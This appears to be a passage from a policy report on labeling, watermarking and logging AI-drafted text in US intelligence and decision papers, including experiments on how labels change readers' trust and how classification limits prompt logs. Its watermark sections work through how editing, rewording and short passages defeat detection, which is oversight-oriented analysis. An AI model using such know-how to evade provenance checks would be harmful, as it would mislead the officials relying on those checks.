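Taken literally, "in whole or in part" covers a document with one AI-written sentence, a much lower threshold than the one in ICD 505. Probably few people follow it to the letter. When the U.S. Marine Corps adopted GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, the service's *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) told users to verify the platform's output and held them accountable for the results. The message referred to the earlier guidance but did not mention labels.

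Under a Pentagon-wide public affairs instruction, images made or edited with generative AI should cite its use, according to ExecutiveGov. The instruction covers what the department shows the public, not internal papers that officers prepare for their superiors. The Office of Personnel Management advised civilian employees to follow their own agency's policy on disclosure, DeLaCerda noted in 2024.

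No public rule appears to require labels on the NSC staff's decision papers. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping AI use within the law, but it doesn't require labels. The NSC may have an internal rule. If it doesn't, routine Army memos have clearer labeling guidance than NSC papers on whether to go to war.

Differences in label wording could make machine-drafted documents harder to find. An October 2026 cable ordered State Department staff to use President Trump's term "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). If State's labels follow the cable and other departments keep writing "AI," a search for one term will miss documents marked with the other. A fixed code shared by all agencies would avoid this.

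### Signed file metadata

Two technical methods could mark documents without relying on anyone to remember to do it. One attaches a signed note to a file, usually in a format called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that creates the file records how it did so, computes a hash of the contents and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the note and whether the file has changed since.

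Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it adds such notes to supported files, including common image formats. These notes would be useful for a map or photograph in a briefing. They do little to mark a sentence, because an analyst who copies a line out of the file leaves the note behind. Converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can also remove the note, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

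### Statistical text watermarks

A text watermark travels with the words because it consists of a pattern in the choice of words. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, describe a well-known version that they credit to Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to split the vocabulary into favored tokens and the rest. It then makes the favored ones slightly more likely. After one phrase it may favor "shift" over "move," and after another the reverse, so a reader notices nothing. A detector that has the key repeats each split and counts how many tokens fall on the favored side. The score is:

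z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of favored tokens, and γ is the share of tokens expected to be favored by chance. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the number expected by chance.

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and the watermark raises the share of favored tokens to 65%. A 200-token passage then has 130 favored tokens, and a 60-token paragraph has 39. If an editor rewrites half of the 200-token passage, the 100 surviving tokens include 65 favored ones and the 100 new tokens include about 50 by chance, for a total of about 115.

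| Passage | Favored tokens | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | 100 | 30 ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2 |
| 60 tokens, unedited | 39 | 30 | 9 ÷ √15 ≈ 2.3 |
| 200 tokens, half rewritten | 115 | 100 | 15 ÷ √50 ≈ 2.1 |

Fewer than one unwatermarked text in 50,000 would score 4.2 by chance, but between 1% and 2% would reach 2.1 or 2.3. An agency that screened 5,000 human-written paragraphs and flagged everything above 2.1 would wrongly flag about 90 of them. If it raised the cutoff to 4, it would probably flag none of them but would also miss the short paragraph and the edited passage.

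At this strength, an unedited passage needs about 178 tokens, or 130 words, to reach a score of 4. Rewriting half of it halves the signal, so the passage must be four times as long, about 530 words, to reach the same score. Few paragraphs in a decision paper come close to that length.

Even the score of 2.1 is a best case, because the table assumes that the editor rewrote one continuous half of the passage. Each split depends on the tokens before it, so one edit can also disrupt the signal in the words that follow, as Diaa and colleagues point out. If the editor instead changed half the words at random, and each split depended on just the previous token, only about 50 of the 200 tokens would still carry the signal. The score would fall to about 1.1, which is too low to be evidence of a watermark.

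Watermarks also work poorly in intelligence prose. Anthropic says its watermark is sparser in factual passages because the model can't swap one word for another where only one is correct. The model has little choice of words for names, dates, places and weapon types. If half the tokens in a passage are of this kind, that lowers the score as much as rewriting half the passage would.

Recent research has made watermarks more robust, but tests of light editing are weak evidence that a watermark would survive an analyst's reworking of a model's draft. *ByteMark* (2026) tested several methods after deleting about 15% of the words in a text or inserting 15% more tokens at random. For most methods, a watermarked text still outscored a human-written one more than 95% of the time. But *ByteMark* warns that this result doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a cutoff chosen for unedited text.

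Some newer watermarks tie the signal to a sentence's meaning, so rewording damages it less. The one in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) stayed fairly detectable even after edits to 50% of the words, and it generally withstood synonym substitution better than deletion. This is an improvement for the edited passage in the table, but it would help less when an analyst corrects "plans to move" to "has discussed moving," because that edit changes the meaning.

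An assessment usually contains text from both people and models, so a detector also has to find where the model's passages begin and end. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) tested methods for this on text in which people's edits made up 10% or 25% of the total. An analyst who rewrites half of a summary changes twice the largest share tested.

### Watermarks in commercial models

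Many commercial models now have text watermarks, mostly because of European law. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. This method uses the key to make choices between suitable words that would otherwise be random. It does so without consistently favoring one set of words, but it is also less reliable on short or heavily edited text. Anthropic lists all its current models as watermarked, and the watermark also applies when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The company's public explanations don't address classified networks.

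To check for the watermark, an agency would need access to Anthropic's detector. Anthropic limits access to eligible organizations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media and researchers, along with some businesses. The detector can't identify text from another company's model, which would have a different key. It also can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, so it can't show whether an influence was "substantial" under ICD 505.

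Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the opposite worry, that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could mark them as AI text. That is correct for translation. Proofreading is much less of a concern, because Anthropic says a light edit leaves nearly all of the person's words in place and may not be detectable.

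Agencies should not use commercial AI detectors to police analysts. These detectors need no key because they look for phrases and patterns typical of machine writing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine of them after altering human-written text as well as machine text. With cutoffs that wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered human documents, some detectors flagged up to 100% of altered human documents. Inserting invisible characters, which can slip in when people copy text between programs, was enough to cause false flags on up to 98% of them. False flags were most common in short texts, and decision papers are short.

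An agency that keeps a full log can use software to compare each sentence in a draft with the outputs the model gave that analyst, which works much better than checking for a watermark. A 40-word match with a logged output is convincing evidence that the text came from the model, even though a watermark would be useless in a passage that short. The match also leads the investigator to the prompt. A watermark is a reasonable backup for long passages that came from outside the agency's own systems.

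### If all text is AI-assisted

A common objection to labels is that they will soon be on everything, and the government is heading that way. The Pentagon sends Congress more than 1,400 reports a year, and its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has urged staff to write them with GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*. The State Department received $18.2 million to bring generative AI to its diplomats, much of whose work feeds into written cables, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*.

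A label that reads only "AI-assisted" gives readers little information once nearly every document carries it. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. If half of all documents carry the label, its presence or absence gives the reader one bit. If 98% carry it, the average drops to about 0.14 bits. But a label that reports which of four equally common tasks the model did gives two bits, even if every document carries such a label.

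Widespread use of AI is therefore a reason to make labels more specific. A deputy secretary who assumes that a model was used on every page still needs to know whether it corrected the punctuation or chose which options the paper presents.

Widespread use also makes unmarked text harder to interpret, since staff may have used no AI or may have forgotten to add the label. DeLaCerda rejected requiring a statement on every document, including those written without AI, by comparing it with plagiarism. The Air Force expects writers not to plagiarize but doesn't make them certify it each time. DeLaCerda added, however, that a statement on every document would become more appropriate if people came to use AI routinely without attribution. It is probably appropriate now for papers that go to senior officials, and "No AI used" would add only three words.

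### The European exception for edited text

European law treats human-reviewed text differently. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organizations to disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest comes from AI, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. A European intelligence service would not have to follow this rule in its classified work, because the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, and a secret assessment isn't a publication.

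If US agencies adopted the exemption, almost every label would disappear, because editors review every finished assessment and an agency takes responsibility for it. The port assessment would have qualified, although none of its reviewers had compared the sentence with the original report. The exemption makes more sense for a newspaper, whose readers mainly need somebody to hold responsible for mistakes, than for an official who needs to find a mistake before deciding whether to move ships.

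The Commission's non-binding guidelines are more useful on what counts as a review, and they set a demanding standard. According to DLA Piper, reviewers must have the competence to judge the text, enough time and information, and real authority to change or reject it. The review has to include fact-checking, and correcting only spelling and grammar may not be enough. US agencies could apply the same conditions to anyone who signs an AI certification, which would rule out an editor who had five minutes and no access to the sixty reports.

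The guidelines also cancel the exemption if AI rewrites the text after the human has approved it. A US certification should lapse in the same way. In the port example, if the CIA had checked and certified the sentence and an NSC staff member then had a model shorten it, the certification would no longer apply to the words in front of the official. Software could detect the change with the kind of signature that C2PA uses for files. If the certifier signs a hash of the approved sentence, the check fails if anyone changes a word, and somebody has to compare the new version with the original report.

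## Do AI labels help readers judge what they read?

An official who learns that a model summarized the reporting behind a paragraph may trust the paragraph less. Lower trust helps if the paragraph is wrong but does harm if it is right, so a good label should lower trust in faulty text more than in sound text.

### Lower trust is not better judgment

Suppose officials rate, from 0 to 10, how far they would rely on each of several machine-drafted paragraphs. Some paragraphs match their source reports, and others contain an error like the dropped condition in the port example. The average ratings below are invented.

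| Label | Sound paragraphs | Faulty paragraphs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Lowers trust in everything equally | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lowers trust mainly in faulty text | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The gap measures discrimination, or how well readers tell sound text from faulty text. The label in the second row lowers every paragraph's rating by two points, so the gap doesn't change. If officials act on anything they rate above 5.5, they act on both sound and faulty paragraphs when there is no label, on neither with the second row's label, and on only the sound ones with the third row's label.

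A general drop in trust can still be worth having when acting on a false report would be far worse than ignoring a true one. But officials can get that caution without a label by demanding more evidence before they act.

If every machine-drafted paragraph carries the same notice, the notice can't show readers which paragraphs are wrong. It can help them tell accurate paragraphs from inaccurate ones only by changing how they read, for example by prompting them to check the text against its sources. The official in the port example can't easily do that, because the sixty reports are at the CIA.

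### What a plain AI label does

Labeling a text as AI-written seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

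Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message, and their support rose by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label probably removed no more than about a fifth of the message's effect. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it.

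Older participants were a partial exception, as they were about three points less persuaded with the AI label than with the human-expert label. Many senior officials are older, but age was one of five characteristics the researchers checked, and this comparison doesn't show how older people respond to an AI label compared with no label. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so the experiment could not show whether a label helps people notice false messages.

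In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, from 1 to 5. Half the comments were sound, and half contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Flawed comments scored 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with an AI label, so the AI label did not help readers spot bad reasoning. Labels that credited a human or a "human with AI assistance" made readers worse at spotting it. They raised the scores of flawed comments to 3.35 and 3.37, which shrank the gap between sound and flawed comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. People who saw either of these labels also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, which suggests that they read less carefully.

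This is a reason to avoid the phrase "AI-assisted," which SCSP used for the CIA's first AI-generated report. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished them. In the port example, the idea of a plan came from the model, so the phrase would reassure the official about the sentence that was wrong.

A more explicit warning can lower people's trust in an AI system without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. Participants who saw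 these warnings were still about as sure they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

A quarrel with a friend is very different from a decision about whether to send ships, but an official who already favors sending them may be just as pleased to read a paper that agrees. The result also matters for how agencies evaluate their labels. An agency that only surveyed officials about their trust in labeled papers could conclude that the labels worked even if they had changed no one's decision.

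Labels can also change how people read the unlabeled text around them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated. But they also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more skeptical of true claims with labeled AI images. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites similar research in which people often treated content without a warning as if somebody had verified it.

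This is a serious problem for intelligence agencies, because they may withhold the notice and their labels often get lost when text is copied. If officials get used to seeing labels, they may assume that a person wrote and checked an unlabeled half-sentence that came from a model. Partial labeling could then be worse than no labeling for the AI text it misses.

### Labels that show what supports the text

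Readers judge a text better when its label tells them something about the evidence. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and the researchers had invented the others, including one about silk-making under a fictional Chinese dynasty. Each participant read one summary with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel showing how many of its claims had support, such as "5/5."

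| Label | True summaries | False summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

Without a label, readers could not tell the true summaries from the false ones. The evidence panel lowered trust in the false summaries and raised it in the true ones. The plain banner also helped somewhat, unlike the AI label in the fallacy experiment. True summaries scored higher with the banner than without it, so Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the banner as a crude penalty that discounts accurate text too.

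The exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable because the design did not pair every topic with every label. For example, all the true unlabeled summaries were about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk or matcha. Some of the difference may come from what people find believable about each subject.

The larger limitation is that the researchers set the panel by hand, so it was always right. They separately tested software meant to produce the score automatically, using 200 AI answers, of which 41 were wrong. Given one correct answer and one wrong one, the software would score the correct one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its count of supporting sources did no better than chance, because the web contains plenty of support for popular misconceptions. The most useful component had the model answer the same question five times and checked whether the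 answers contradicted each other. It reached 60%, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

The closest equivalent in a decision paper is a statement that a named analyst compared paragraph 3 with report 31. An analyst who actually opens the report should do far better than 54%. But Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when the panel is wrong. Readers gave the panel so much weight that they would probably have followed it even then, so a false statement that an analyst checked the report could do more damage than no statement at all.

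### Tests with soldiers, analysts and officials

Most participants in experiments on AI labels are members of the public who read about subjects that don't affect them. A few studies come closer to national-security work.

In the largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. They were studying automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

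Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. This correlation is a reason to test short AI briefings for officials before relying on them, though it doesn't prove that such a briefing would make an official too trusting.

The experiment also tested a kind of reliability label by telling some participants that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. The stronger description raised the rate at which people changed their answers by about 1.7 percentage points. In this experiment the extra trust was a mistake, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The wording also had less effect on people who already distrusted AI. An endnote about a model's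 test results may therefore have little effect on the officials who are most suspicious of the model.

Future officers did better on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

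The cadets also paid attention to the reliability description. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. People trained to ask how well a system has performed may get more out of a specific label than the average reader. However, the study can't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft in practice rounds without any advice.

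Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of rounds. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. This makes it weak evidence on whether the cadets were too suspicious of good advice.

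Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute wrote *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) on commission from GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency) and the Joint Intelligence Organisation (which supports the country's central intelligence assessments). They interviewed 30 analysts and officials, individually or in groups, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an election-security scenario. The officials received invented results from an imaginary AI classifier.

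Participants scrutinized the AI's results much more than they would most other intelligence, and wanted other sources to confirm them. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. People with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant said they knew so little about AI that "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

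The exercise shows that mentioning AI can leave some officials unable to decide at all, a drawback that experiments with the public would miss. It does not prove that labels make officials careful, because no comparison group received the same intelligence without being told about the AI, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. The exercise also did not measure whether officials could tell right results from wrong ones.

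Participants in the British study generally thought that a finished assessment only needs to say that AI was used, because the analyst has already allowed for the model's weaknesses. The experiments with plain labels suggest that this is not enough. Hughes and colleagues recommended keeping the main text readable for everybody and offering technical detail on request. A short, specific notice supported by a full log would fit that recommendation.

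Training may work better than labels for some tasks. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones, before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 15 points. Most of the gain came from recognizing real photographs as real, so the analysts had not just become more suspicious, which had happened in some earlier training experiments. Every analyst took the lesson between the two rounds, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

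That lesson worked because the images contained visible clues, such as malformed hands or impossible shadows. A similar lesson would not have helped the analyst, because the model's sentence about the port contains no such clue.

### How far the results apply to decision papers

No public experiment appears to have tested AI labels on real decision papers. Research also seems to be lacking on whether AI-assisted intelligence leads to better decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on those uses of AI, found no paper in its collection that measured this.

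Officials differ from the public in ways that could make labels more useful to them. They can ask the analyst questions, they have staff who can check the sources, and they will bear the consequences of a mistake. They may also penalize AI less when their own agency has approved the system. The cadets differed from the public, so percentages from a general survey may not apply to a deputy secretary.

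Other features of the experiments apply well to officials. Participants usually had only the page in front of them, and so does an official with ten minutes to read. Neither can tell from fluent prose whether the text has left out a condition. When sound and faulty paragraphs carry the same notice, it helps an experienced official tell them apart no more than it helps anyone else.

An agency could run the missing test itself by taking old decision papers and planting a known error in half of them. Officials would receive versions with no label, a plain AI label, or a statement of what an analyst had checked. The agency could use the sound papers to see whether a label made officials reject good work. Some papers should also carry a false statement of checking, because such a statement should help only if it is true.

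Such a test would need more people than the British exercise had. Suppose officials catch the planted error in 40% of unlabeled papers and 60% of labeled ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readings needed for each version is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

Three versions would require about 280 readings of flawed papers, or 35 officials reading eight each. In practice the agency would need somewhat more readings, because one person's readings tend to be similar. This is a modest effort for an agency that plans to put AI into all its analytic platforms.

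### What labels do to the people who write

A label can only help readers if writers add it, and the risk of losing trust gives them a reason not to. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. The drop appeared across different kinds of work and for both supervisors and subordinates. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not prevent it.

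These experiments measured trust in the writer, so they don't show whether readers judged the work any better or worse. They also don't show that people hide their AI use to avoid losing trust, though that is a reasonable inference. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes a clear gap between the disclosure readers expect and what writers provide. An analyst's career depends on the confidence of editors and officials, which makes it tempting not to disclose AI use. The loss of trust may be smaller in an agency whose director is publicly promoting AI, and it may fade as AI use becomes normal.

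Silence also has a risk. According to University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the findings suggest that people lose even more trust if somebody exposes their AI use later. Suppose disclosure costs an analyst one unit of trust and exposure costs two. If p is the chance of exposure, hiding the AI use pays when:

2p < 1, or p < 50%

An analyst who pastes chatbot text into a word processor without disclosing it might put the chance of being caught at 5%. If the agency routinely compares drafts with its AI logs, the chance is close to 100% for copied text, and disclosing it becomes the better choice. Better still, the platform could add a notice of AI use automatically. Analysts would then have no decision to make, and honest analysts would not look worse than colleagues who kept quiet.

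A duty to certify might instead encourage writers to check the model's work. No one seems to have tested this directly. The nearest support is research cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the designs that best reduce over-reliance get people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. A signature box does neither, so a form like the sample endnote, which has an entry for the basis of each line, is more promising.

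An agency can test whether its form works by using the log to compare how often analysts open the reports behind a summary before and after the rule takes effect. If they don't open the reports more often, the certificate only adds a human name to unchecked text. In the fallacy experiment, crediting a human made readers more willing to accept bad reasoning, so such a certificate could leave officials worse off than no label would.

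## How does classification limit logging and labeling?

The log of the port exchange contains sixty intelligence reports, and even a one-line label can reveal how an agency got its information. Secrecy rules therefore limit who may read the log and how much detail a label may include.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still governs US classification, sets three levels by how much harm a leak could cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To see a document, a reader needs both a clearance and a work-related reason, known as need-to-know. Compartments restrict access further, to people an agency has admitted to a particular program or type of source. Control markings can add other limits, such as a ban on sharing with foreign governments.

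### How to mark a machine summary

ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each intelligence agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a model could reasonably "reveal or recreate" classified data it has processed. If it could, every output normally takes the highest classification level and the most restrictive control markings of all that data. Otherwise, staff classify the output as they would comparable material produced without AI.

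The directive refers to data to which the AI "has been exposed" but does not define exposure. A model trained on Top Secret cables has clearly been exposed to them, since it might reproduce one months later. A model without such training that reads sixty reports in a prompt can repeat them in that conversation but keeps nothing afterwards, unless the platform gives it a memory. It makes sense to assess exposure separately for each conversation, counting the prompt, retrieved documents, saved memory and any classified training data. On the broadest reading, one analyst's Top Secret prompt would raise the marking on everything the model later wrote for anyone.

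Suppose two of the sixty port reports are Top Secret. Report 12 is an intercept in a compartment with the invented name LANTERN, and the agency is not allowed to share report 47 with foreign governments. An analyst asks for a summary and gets one three lines long.

| Line in the summary | Where it came from | Marking if a person had written it | Marking under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port has two freight berths and a rail link | Report 4, a translated newspaper article | Unclassified | Top Secret, LANTERN, no foreign release |
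| The general staff has discussed moving two batteries there if border talks fail | Report 31 | Secret | Top Secret, LANTERN, no foreign release |
| Battery crews practiced loading on Tuesday | Report 12 | Top Secret, LANTERN | Top Secret, LANTERN, no foreign release |

The first line repeats information available in the country's newspapers. But an NSC staff member outside the compartment is not allowed to see it, and the CIA is not allowed to send it to an ally.

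Larger prompts make this more likely. If two of the sixty reports are Top Secret and an analyst attaches k of the sixty at random, the chance of including at least one of the two is:

1 − (60 − k)(59 − k) ÷ (60 × 59)

That comes to 31% for ten reports, 75% for thirty and 100% for all sixty. The easiest remedy is to sort the reports by marking first and ask for a separate summary of each group.

ICD 505 also lets staff choose a different marking if "established classification guidance" supports it. That guidance is mostly in classification guides, which list types of information and the level for each. The exception's usefulness depends on the quality of those guides. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, reported in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that eight of the nine guides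 it reviewed were deficient and that two did not give a level for every item. Those guides came from the Commerce and State departments and the Pentagon's research agency, so the CIA's may be better.

The executive order requires officials who have significant doubt about the right classification level to choose the lower one. ICD 505's default is the opposite. This is understandable, because someone reading a model's sentence may not know which report it came from, whereas someone who writes a sentence usually does.

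The rest of the government has a similar default for database searches. Under *Identification and Markings*, in the online federal code (eCFR), search results take the highest classification level in the database if software cannot determine their actual marking. Staff may not then use those results as the basis for marking another document. If agencies applied that ban to AI summaries, the port analyst would have had to consult a classification guide or the original reports.

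### Can software narrow the marking?

Computer scientists call the spread of restrictive markings "label creep." It matters more for AI agents because they pass material to one another over many steps. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), developers can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents under a rule much like ICD 505's default. Under this rule, everything an agent did after handling sensitive data counted as sensitive. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, when the team was larger, and when only certain agents handled sensitive data, but no layout stopped the spread. With four sensitive steps in a twenty-step task, routing everything through a central coordinator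 raised the share of restricted steps by about five percentage points over the ideal layout. The simulation contained no language model and no way to lower a label, so it shows how the rule spreads labels through a system but not how much useful work an agency would lose.

Running the model again with fewer inputs can lower the label on its answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the inputs that influenced an answer and generates a new answer from only those. The new answer is about as useful as the original and can carry a less restrictive label. In the port example, a rerun on reports 4 and 31 would produce a Secret summary that the NSC staff could read.

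However, the choice of inputs can also reveal information. If the model singled out report 31 because the intercept in report 12 confirmed it, a reader of the new summary learns that the agency takes report 31 seriously. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much each passage of input shifts the model's output. This score could help a human reviewer, but a low score does not make a passage safe to release, because a single name in it may be secret.

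### What a prompt log gives away

ICD 505 also tells agencies to consider compilation. Under the executive order, individually unclassified items may be classified together if they reveal a connection that none reveals alone. For example, a staff member might ask an unclassified chatbot how deep the port's harbor is, when high tide falls in November, and how insurers treat ships in a war zone. These individually harmless questions together suggest a naval operation in November.

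Only an official with the authority to classify new information can decide that a compilation is classified. Software can flag suspicious combinations, but there are too many for officials to check. The forty-person office in the earlier storage example has 2,400 exchanges a day, which form about 2.9 million pairs. Agencies will probably classify the whole log instead.

They have good reason to, because a log of prompts is more revealing than most finished assessments. An assessment contains what an agency concluded. Prompts also show what leaders fear, which options they are weighing and what they do not know. Imagine three requests from the NSC staff on one evening:

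- "What do we do if our ally closes its bases to us?"
- "Compare a blockade with a single warning strike."
- "Does the country have spare radars for these batteries?"

A foreign intelligence service would learn from the first prompt where to apply pressure, and from the second what to prepare for. The third may be the most damaging, because it reveals a gap that the service could fill with false information. Even without the text of the prompts, a jump from five a day about the port to two hundred would show that something was happening.

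A central log also undermines need-to-know because it brings together material from many compartments. Anyone who can search it can see more than any analyst can. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, showed how much one person with broad technical access could take from the National Security Agency.

Agencies may not use these dangers as a pretext for secrecy, because the order forbids them to classify information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. An agency therefore can't classify an entry just because it shows that a model dropped a condition, though in practice the sixty reports attached to the entry would justify secrecy anyway.

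### Protecting the log, and the cost to investigators

Agencies can store each compartment's entries separately, so that a thief or a careless administrator reaches only one compartment's entries. ICD 505 already allows separate registries for AI models whose details an agency may hide from the rest of the intelligence community. But an investigator who searches the main log for the port sentence may then find nothing, and cannot tell whether the entry is hidden or never existed. A pointer in the main log, containing a random number and an office to contact, would solve most of this problem. The marking regulation similarly requires an agency to keep a separate record of which foreign government supplied information when a document conceals it.

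Restricting who can read the log is simpler, but it can make oversight impractical. Special access programs have tighter controls than their classification level requires, and for the most sensitive of them the order lets an agency give access only to ISOO's director. With a similar limit on the forty-person office's log, one reader would have to do the work of 120. Agencies would do better to clear several investigators, let them run narrow searches and record every search.

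An agency could also delete the text and keep only hashes, which protects the content best but leaves an investigator with the least evidence. A hash can confirm that somebody else's copy of the port summary is genuine if the agency also kept the random value it added before hashing. If no copy survives, the hash can't show that the model wrote "plans."

Split custody keeps the text but prevents any office from reading it alone. The agency encrypts the log and divides the key. Suppose the key is 482. The inspector general gets a random number, 159, and the National Archives gets 323, which is 482 − 159. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, because every three-digit key is still possible. The two holders recover the key by adding their numbers and keeping the last three digits.

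The risk for a later investigator is that a holder loses its share or refuses to provide it. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share over 25 years, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing the key is:

two holders, both needed: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

three holders, any two needed: 1 − (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1) = 2.8%

The three-holder version stops a single holder from blocking an inquiry. It uses different mathematics from the addition above, but standard software can handle the calculation. Combined with separate storage and pointers, this version would protect the log well with tolerable overhead. Keeping only hashes would defeat most of the log's purpose.

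### What survives when a report is downgraded

An agency often needs a less sensitive version of an assessment for readers with lower clearances, for allies or for the public. ODNI's ICD 206 tells agencies to keep sourcing information in these copies if they can, but to change or remove whatever is too sensitive for the copy's level. Before public release, they remove all of it. In the port example, the sentence's history might shrink like this:

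| Version | What the reader learns about the sentence's origin |
|---|---|
| Top Secret original | Report 31, the model, the prompt and the human check |
| Secret copy | The same, without details of the two Top Secret reports |
| Copy for an ally | An identifier that the ally cannot look up |
| Public version | Nothing |

Some assessments include a tearline, a line below which the agency prints a version that staff can share more widely. ICD 206 puts the endnotes above the line, so people who receive only the text below it do not get them.

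The agency must keep the fully sourced original together with its downgraded copies, so an investigator with enough access can match each copy to the original. An ally's analyst cannot do this, and if that analyst repeats a sentence from a downgraded copy in a report sent back to Washington, a model may treat it as independent confirmation of the original.

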